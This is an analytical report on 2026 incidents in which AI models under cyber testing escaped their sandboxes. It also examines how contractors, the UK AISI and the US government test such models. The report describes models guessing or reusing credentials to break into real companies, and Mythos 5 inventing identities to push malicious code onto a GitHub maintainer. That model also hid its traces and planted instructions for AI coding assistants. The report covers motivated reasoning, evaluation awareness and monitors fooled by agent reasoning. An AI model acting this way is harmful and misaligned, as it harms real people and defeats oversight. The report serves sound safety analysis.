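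*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1. In a running log of such incidents, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company.

Google had three incidents, all in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company again shared its name with a real one. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company it had reached as real.

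Irregular argues that the incidents show nothing notable about particular models, because the domain at the centre of them was so poorly secured that most leading models could break into it. That is fair as far as hacking skill goes, but whether a model stops seems at least as important as whether it can guess a weak password. Opus 4.7 recognised the site as real in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Google says Gemini stopped, but its account is the only evidence of that, and the tests were not a controlled comparison.

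The labs found out within days of each other, but the public did not:

| Lab | How it learned | Who told the affected organisations | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 24 July (fourth incident: August) | Anthropic contacted all three on 27 July and reached two by 30 July; it later notified the fourth | 30 July (fourth incident: September) |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | OpenAI says they were notified, without saying by whom | 4 August |
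| Meta | Irregular says it told all relevant labs in late July | Irregular says it ensured that they were notified | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | Irregular, at the end of July | Google's security team | 18 September, after press enquiries |

Anthropic warned Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes Irregular as having told all four labs, which is wrong in Anthropic's case. Before Anthropic's warning, Irregular apparently did not know that its tests had been reaching real companies since January. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact in July had not noticed either.

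Google was the only one of the four labs to decide that the public did not need to know, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It reasoned that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that Willison quotes. This is a weak reason when the cause lies in a contractor's environment, because the contractor's other customers would want to know about the fault regardless of how Gemini behaved.

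### Who should have checked the connection

In its July post, Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which are different explanations. A misconfiguration would mean that Irregular intended to seal the network but got a setting wrong, while a misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had different ideas of whether the network was supposed to be sealed.

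Irregular's post-mortem is no clearer. In it, the company says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. (Whether it is critical is a question for the trial on a live network.) Lahav gave Bloomberg the simpler explanation in November. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day. But Sabin's source, who was familiar with the matter, said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access.

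Both explanations are probably partly right. Irregular seems to have had environments that could go online, and nobody made sure they were offline for customers who expected them to be.

The post-mortem also says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August a spokesperson called the cases then known "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which every incident came from a different scenario. The routes to the internet also differed. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model and the early Opus 4.6 both went through the machines they were supposed to attack.

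Irregular's post deals mainly with the company name, which it attributes to "human oversight" in a background check. It does not discuss the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 addresses. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the post gives few details of the repairs.

The check needed would have depended on the route. For Opus 4.7, a tester could have taken a minute to try opening an outside web page from the machine on which the agent started. That check might well have missed the other routes, because the tester would also have had to try every target machine and every credential that the agent could pick up along the way. OpenAI's agents had escaped by a similarly indirect route, through Artifactory.

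Irregular controlled the network, so sealing it was Irregular's job. But Anthropic told its model as fact that there was no internet access, and had not verified this before running the model with its classifiers off. Anthropic also had the transcripts of its own runs, including the one from January. It doesn't really contest its share of the blame, and said in July that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had been expanding its monitoring since the spring, but the expansion had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now requires outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

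It seems fairest to make the contractor responsible for sealing the network and the lab responsible for seeing proof before it hands over an unfiltered model. As eSecurity Planet points out, a company that outsources a security function still carries the risk. In this case each company relied on the other, and the connection stayed open from January until July.

Better monitoring could have shortened that. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), praised Anthropic for reviewing its records but was concerned that nobody seemed to have watched the tests live. Irregular replies in its post-mortem that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security tools raise alarms about everything. This is a reasonable defence for a test meant to be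 online, but in a test meant to be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a fault, and a simple rule could stop the run when it occurs.

Reading the agent's reasoning cannot safely replace watching the network. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor also treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

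### Is a contractor worth using?

The best reason to hire a firm like Irregular is that it knows things the lab does not, and nothing in these incidents suggests that it lacked hacking expertise. In the scenario with the unlucky company name, a malicious employee tries to get into a production database, a realistic threat that takes skill to simulate.

The failures were much more ordinary. Irregular left networks open, missed a real domain in a name check, and ran an environment that switched its targets off after 24 hours, although test runs could last up to 34 hours. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that cutting off internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, was more forgiving and suggested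 that the field needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt's view is more convincing, since Irregular itself thinks that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. A lab that hires a contractor for its expertise in attack therefore cannot assume that the contractor is also expert in containment.

The second advantage is that a contractor can give the same tasks to models from several labs. This makes scores easier to compare and lets the contractor see trends that no single lab can. It also allowed Anthropic's discovery in July to reach OpenAI through Irregular within two days. If each lab had written its own tests, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to suspect that the same thing had happened to it.

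But it had happened to OpenAI because the labs shared a contractor. Irregular reused a fictional company name across customers, so models from several labs attacked the same real domain. Four separate contractors would surely have made their own mistakes, but they would have been unlikely to send everyone's models to the same poorly defended website. Labs could keep most of the benefit of sharing if contractors wrote common tasks and each lab, or a government institute, ran them on a network that it controls and has checked. OpenAI's experience shows that a lab's own network can also fail, but it would be clear who was responsible for sealing it.

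The tested company chooses and pays the contractor, so a contractor that wants more work has a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers. There is no evidence that Irregular ever adjusted a score in a customer's favor, and having several large customers presumably makes it less dependent on any one of them.

The relationship did affect what the public learned. On 7 August Martin asked Irregular whether any other clients had been affected. Irregular declined to say, although by its own account it had told all the relevant labs, including Google, in late July. It wrote in its post-mortem that it had waited to publish until after its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. Such discretion is normal in a contractor and usually welcome, but for another six weeks it left Google to decide whether anyone else should hear about the fourth lab. A contractor that works under such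 terms can give a lab a second opinion, but it cannot be relied on to warn anyone else.

The labs' schedules may have done more damage than their influence over the results. Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot partly because they usually came hundreds of turns into a run. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A contractor that has 48 hours to deliver thousands of runs has little time to read the long ones. Irregular now says it will greatly expand its manual review, but it can do that properly only if the labs, which are in a hurry to release their models, agree to wait longer for results.

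## Testing by a government institute: the UK AI Security Institute

A government institute can disclose an incident without waiting for its customers to do so first. AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents it was testing had targeted real people, and it told the public a week later, naming both models involved. But the agents had been doing this for up to three days before AISI noticed, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

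### Access by agreement

AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is close to the centre of government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI Adviser, according to a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*.

AISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have memoranda with the UK government, and AISI says each includes commitments to work with the institute. *Updates on AISI's work* also records a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities. The institute has tested models before release since at least late 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet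 and OpenAI's o1.

Companies join these arrangements voluntarily, but they give AISI generous access. AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, which ordinary customers cannot do. For its follow-up to the July incident, it could also read the full reasoning of every model it analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two. It did 122 runs in all, inside virtual machines that kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. In 10 runs, an agent acted outside the test's scope on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

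| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine runs, about one in five, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately leaked its login details so that others could find them. OpenAI's agents had built their message board in much the same way a few weeks earlier.

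The clean record of the other five models doesn't prove much either. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that strayed as often as Mythos 5 would have roughly a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without straying.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

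None of this worked, because the strangers involved were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances and that several cases came close to causing harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, when staff correctly identified the source of an alert but let the test continue. However, the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, three days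 before AISI's alert. The alert also depended partly on GitHub's network restrictions, because the agent was using Tor to get around some of them.

AISI stopped all related evaluations that day and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It carried on with simulated tests, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

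### What AISI got wrong

AISI first points to the difficulty of the ranges and to a mistake in the prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This resembles OpenAI's experience with the tasks its models had never solved. But some of the agents in July had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly and went out of scope anyway.

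The prompt contained no specific instruction against using the open connection or deceiving people, because it had not previously been clear to AISI that a model with alignment training needed one. By the time of these runs, the institute had good reason to doubt that alignment training was enough. Its own study of cheating on cyber tests had come out on 21 July, four days before the first out-of-scope action. The cheating in that study, searching for answers and attacking the wrong machine, was very different from inventing people to put pressure on a volunteer. But anyone who had read the study would have expected the agents to ignore some limits, including ones the testers had spelled out.

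AISI also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. A general system detected the unusual traffic afterwards and raised the alarm.

Finally, the institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not reassess it quickly enough. The original decision looks defensible, because as late as December 2025 the government could still state in its press release that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By April 2026, though, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

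AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the ranges. As at OpenAI, the tests in which a model had permission to attack were less protected than more ordinary work. AISI is now adding these controls to the ranges, and says it will grant internet access only where somebody has justified it.

The institute's summary was too generous in describing the episode as precisely the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover, brought to light "in a controlled evaluation". The evaluation did uncover something important, but it lacked the control that mattered to the maintainer, who had to stop the attack without knowing that a government was running it.

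### Replaying the attack

When AISI disclosed the incident, it did not know whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, called this uncertain. The transcript pointed both ways. At one stage the agent reasoned that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", and yet it treated the developers as characters in the exercise. (In the PyPI incident, the same model had taken the year 2026 as a sign that everything was simulated.)

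On 23 October the institute published a study of the question. Its accompanying post, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. In the study itself, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made use of a routine feature of long runs. An agent eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software replaces the older text with a summary and the agent carries on from there. The researchers took the summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and edited it. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Then they did two things with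 each version:

- They let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its commands so that nothing touched the real internet.
- They asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

Mythos 5's answers improved as the evidence accumulated. With about four additions, most of them stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

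That last result may understate the effect of such an order, because a tester would normally put it in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of past work. Still, the success rate of 88% is close to the 90% that Anthropic got from a fresh reminder in its replays of the PyPI run. A clear statement of scope evidently helps a great deal, and AISI should have given one, but it can't replace a network control. If 43 runs reached this point and each contained the warning, one would still expect about five attacks.

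Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't justify the change.

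The researchers also note that every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is less decisive than it sounds, because they knew the maintainer was real, and people more easily overlook bad arguments for conclusions they know are true. The comparison between models does not have this problem, since the researchers used the same list for all of them, so it seems to be better evidence.

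Models' answers and actions may also differ for the simpler reason that a direct question makes a model think about harm, and nobody asks one during the task. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In July, having a separate copy of the model answer the question before the agent contacted anyone outside would probably have failed, because Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer with the evidence actually available.

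Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five of the other six models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Are the newer models better?

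To find out whether the events of July were a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned target, and AISI recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
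|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

AISI designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates don't estimate how often a model would attack in an ordinary test. The models' reasons are at least as informative as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, and a more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. This may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

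GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside its assigned scope, and they recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 said the same thing in July about a real person.

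Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI, after the two had exchanged findings. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

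Anthropic and AISI also broadly agree about the causes. In August Anthropic attributed both its own incidents and AISI's to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI likewise suspects that training favoured finishing tasks, but it lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether later Claude models behave better because of improved training or because the models realise they are being evaluated. AISI is not confident that training explains the improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models did so far more often.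 A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave differently when it has no such suspicion.

Anthropic's own figures give some support to this caution. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice, as measured from the model's internal workings. It was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

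Settling the dispute requires that estimate. Until someone produces it, AISI's position is the safer one for a tester to adopt, because containing a well-behaved model does far less harm than trusting one that behaved well only because it was being tested. The dispute also shows, in a small way, why an outside tester is useful. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the explanation that credits its training, and without AISI the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation of the improvement.

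### What a public tester adds

AISI does not sell models or lose money when a release slips. It has shown some willingness to embarrass the companies it depends on. On 28 September, for instance, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out these supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. A contractor could have found the same thing, but Irregular's conduct over the summer suggests that the public would have heard about it only when the customer was ready.

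It is more accurate to call AISI "independent of the labs" than "independent". The government that runs it has also signed broader agreements with the companies it tests, and its technology chief advises the Prime Minister, so it is not far removed from politics. No sign has emerged that either connection has affected a result.

AISI's ability to compare models from different companies is a more solid advantage. It ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same ranges under the same conditions and found that Mythos 5 went out of scope much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could not have established this from its own records. AISI can also test models with public weights from companies that have no agreement with it. In July, it and its American counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

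The third argument is that a state body can draw on the security services. AISI has argued since 2024 that government evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information and expertise into their tests. That is plausible for tests involving power stations or military networks, where the relevant knowledge is secret. The July incident provides no evidence for it. A simulated network of the usual kind can be built without secret information, and proximity to the National Cyber Security Centre did not lead anyone to close the internet connection.

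### Voluntary access and familiar mistakes

Because access is voluntary, AISI sees only what the companies choose to show it, which is unlikely to include research prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. For the same reason, the October study could establish how Mythos 5 behaved but not how it came to behave that way.

A subtler worry is that an institute that relies on companies' goodwill will soften its findings to keep it. The record so far is fairly reassuring. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after AISI named Anthropic's model in August, the company said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more. Anthropic later shared its findings. By 1 December, two months after the unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI was again testing OpenAI's models on its hardest range, with safeguards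 disabled. But neither company has yet had to choose between AISI's access and a release that mattered to it, and a voluntary agreement gives the institute little recourse if one does.

The incident shows that public servants can make the same errors as the private sector. AISI had recent written evidence that models ignore limits, good controls that it used elsewhere, and staff who knew how to contain an attack. Much the same could be said of OpenAI. The two differed in how they responded once they knew. AISI stopped within the hour, told GitHub and the users the agents had approached, published its mistakes and invited an outside review by METR. This response makes AISI more trustworthy than the incident alone would suggest, but it would have done little to help the maintainer if the code had been accepted.

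### A state body and private people

One objection applies only to a government tester. A stranger attacked by a company's agent is the victim of a careless business, but people reasonably expect a government to need some authority before it deceives them or tries to break into their systems, whatever its position under hacking law turns out to be. AISI's agent belonged to the British state, and it invented people to deceive a volunteer programmer without anyone having authorised this. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the recent run of incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry. Those questions are harder for a government because of the authority it is expected to have.

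It also damages the institute's other work. In the same post that disclosed the attack, AISI advised organisations to be cautious about code from outsiders and to sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warning service. The advice was sound, but developers who have learned that suspicious code may come from a government test have another reason to hesitate before reporting an attack to a government agency or sharing their records with it.

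This is a reason to hold a public tester to a stricter rule on internet access than a private one. It does not seem a sufficient reason to keep governents out of the field, since the same agents would have treated the maintainer no better if a contractor had run them. AISI now requires a justification for each open connection. Someone outside the team that wants the result should have to approve each justification, because the people on the other end of the connection cannot object.

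## Voluntary federal testing in the United States

The US government also tests frontier models before their release and, like the British government, needs the companies' consent to do so. But it has become much more secretive about this testing. Britain's AISI publishes many of its results, whereas the main American tester was told in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews. Only participating companies may see the rules of a new federal testing scheme.

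### From the first agreements to the June order

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department founded an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, NIST reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

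In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but FedScoop reported that the institute's main job stayed largely the same.

In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. The model's abilities led the administration, which had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome, to begin reconsidering its position. In early May the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first.

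Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate the three companies' models before release and that an interagency task force would let officials from across the government test them, sometimes in classified settings. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

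The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order that would give other agencies the leading role. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The signed order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department had run the existing programme, to the officials whom the lead agencies have to consult.

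### How a model goes through the framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Those two companies and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the framework with a larger group on 4 August. The White House still had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

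The outline is public, however, because the executive order prescribes it. The text, which appeared as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), provides for roughly these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides whether the model reaches a classified threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, as well as the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
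3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has selected together with the government. The purpose is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools.

The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days, depending on how long the partners have exclusive access. The order sets no length for that access and no criteria for choosing partners. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

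A month is plenty of time to run existing tests, since Irregular usually has only two or three days for testing. But it is a short time to write new tests, so the government needs to have harder tasks ready before a model can solve the old ones.

The window also works only for models headed for release, so OpenAI could have followed every step of the framework without showing anyone the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

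Access comes with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These seem meant mainly to protect the developer against theft and leaks. The order does not mention protecting third parties from the model during a test, for example with outbound network controls, and does not require an agency to tell anyone if the model escapes. The unpublished framework may deal with both. Its drafters were finishing it as the July incidents became public, so they probably considered the problem, but outsiders cannot check.

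### Whether a lab can refuse or release anyway

Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If a model reaches the threshold, the government would like early access to it, but the order sets no standard that the model must then meet and names nobody who has to approve its release. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the company decides what to do about the result. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

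The government has already stopped a release by other means. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who work for the company. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added more safeguards. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing the model on 9 July.

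Anthropic's 2024 agreement to give the government early access did not protect the company from any of this. A lab deciding whether to cooperate now knows that officials worried about a model have stronger powers available, regardless of the framework's terms. The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. That overstates the framework's own force, since companies can decline to take part, but it fairly describes companies' position after the events of June.

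Export controls are also a clumsy way to deal with a model that is dangerously good at hacking. The June directive was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American defenders. It would be fairer to the labs to publish a rule on which test results justify a delay, who may order one and how a company can appeal. The rule would also make the results matter more, because there is currently no set consequence when a model crosses the classified threshold.

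### Commerce, the White House and the NSA

The executive order did not settle which agency should lead. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

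The order's text supports that complaint. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the scheme and does not name CAISI. The move towards the defence agencies had started earlier. In late April, Cairncross's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

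CAISI's advantages are its testing experience and its working relationships with the labs. As a civilian body, it can also discuss its findings publicly more easily than a spy agency can. The administration renamed the centre this autumn, and its new mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it the lead on unclassified evaluations and requires it to coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies. The page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the pause on publishing was not total. An American agency presumably finds it easier to be frank about Chinese models than about American ones.

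But the centre is weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre also has its own conflict of interest. Its mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives it a reason not to find American models dangerous.

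The National Cyber Director can get departments to work together and has direct access to the President. That is useful when a test result means banks and power companies need to patch their software quickly. But the office coordinates policy and would have to rely on another organization's testers.

The NSA knows the most about hacking. Because its work includes breaking into foreign systems, it can judge whether a model has found a new technique or repeated a familiar one, and it can compare the model with attackers whose methods are secret. CAISI could not easily acquire that knowledge, and a contractor could probably acquire only part of it.

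The NSA could itself make use of a model that would be dangerous in a criminal's hands. When its director rules that a model is covered, the government can ask for access a month before almost anyone else gets it, so the agency may benefit from its own ruling. A test might also reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software, and the NSA would then have to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the flaw for espionage. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to get vulnerabilities patched, but it does not require testers to report what a model finds to the clearinghouse.

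No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused its position, although a classified process would be unlikely to produce any. The obvious protection is a rule against using a model for operations during the test period. The order calls for terms on "use", but they are not public. This is a current issue for Anthropic because the administration designated it a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

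In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agency is equipped to catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. They would probably be good at finding technical errors, but they seem a weaker check on the NSA's own interests because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. CAISI would be a better check on those interests if it had the money and the security clearances.

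### Changes since August

In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is supposed to consult a wide range of people, including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*) reported that Clayton would also lead broad discussions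 of domestic technology and economic policy.

These announcements strengthen the intelligence agencies' position. Clayton, who is now in charge of AI policy, has a main job of overseeing those agencies, including the NSA, which judges the models. As reported, the announcements do not change the steps in the June order, and the NSA director still rules on covered models.

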